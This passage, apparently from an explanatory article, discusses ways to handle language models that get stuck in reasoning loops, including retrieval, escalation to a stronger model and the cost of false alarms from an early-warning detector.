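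If a looping model is missing a fact, retrieving a document can supply it, as Wikipedia pages did for Gemma 4 31B on Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's list questions. Retrieval is less likely to help a model that has all the facts but is stuck on a reasoning step, or one that keeps rechecking a correct answer.

A stronger model may be able to take that step, but sending it every flagged output could be expensive. In the example with a 3% loop rate, the early warning would send it about a quarter of all outputs, and more than nine in ten of those would not have looped. The stronger model should start again from the question, without the text that led to the alarm, because in tests by Pipis and colleagues, a student model's confused text led its teacher into a loop on a problem that the teacher could otherwise solve.
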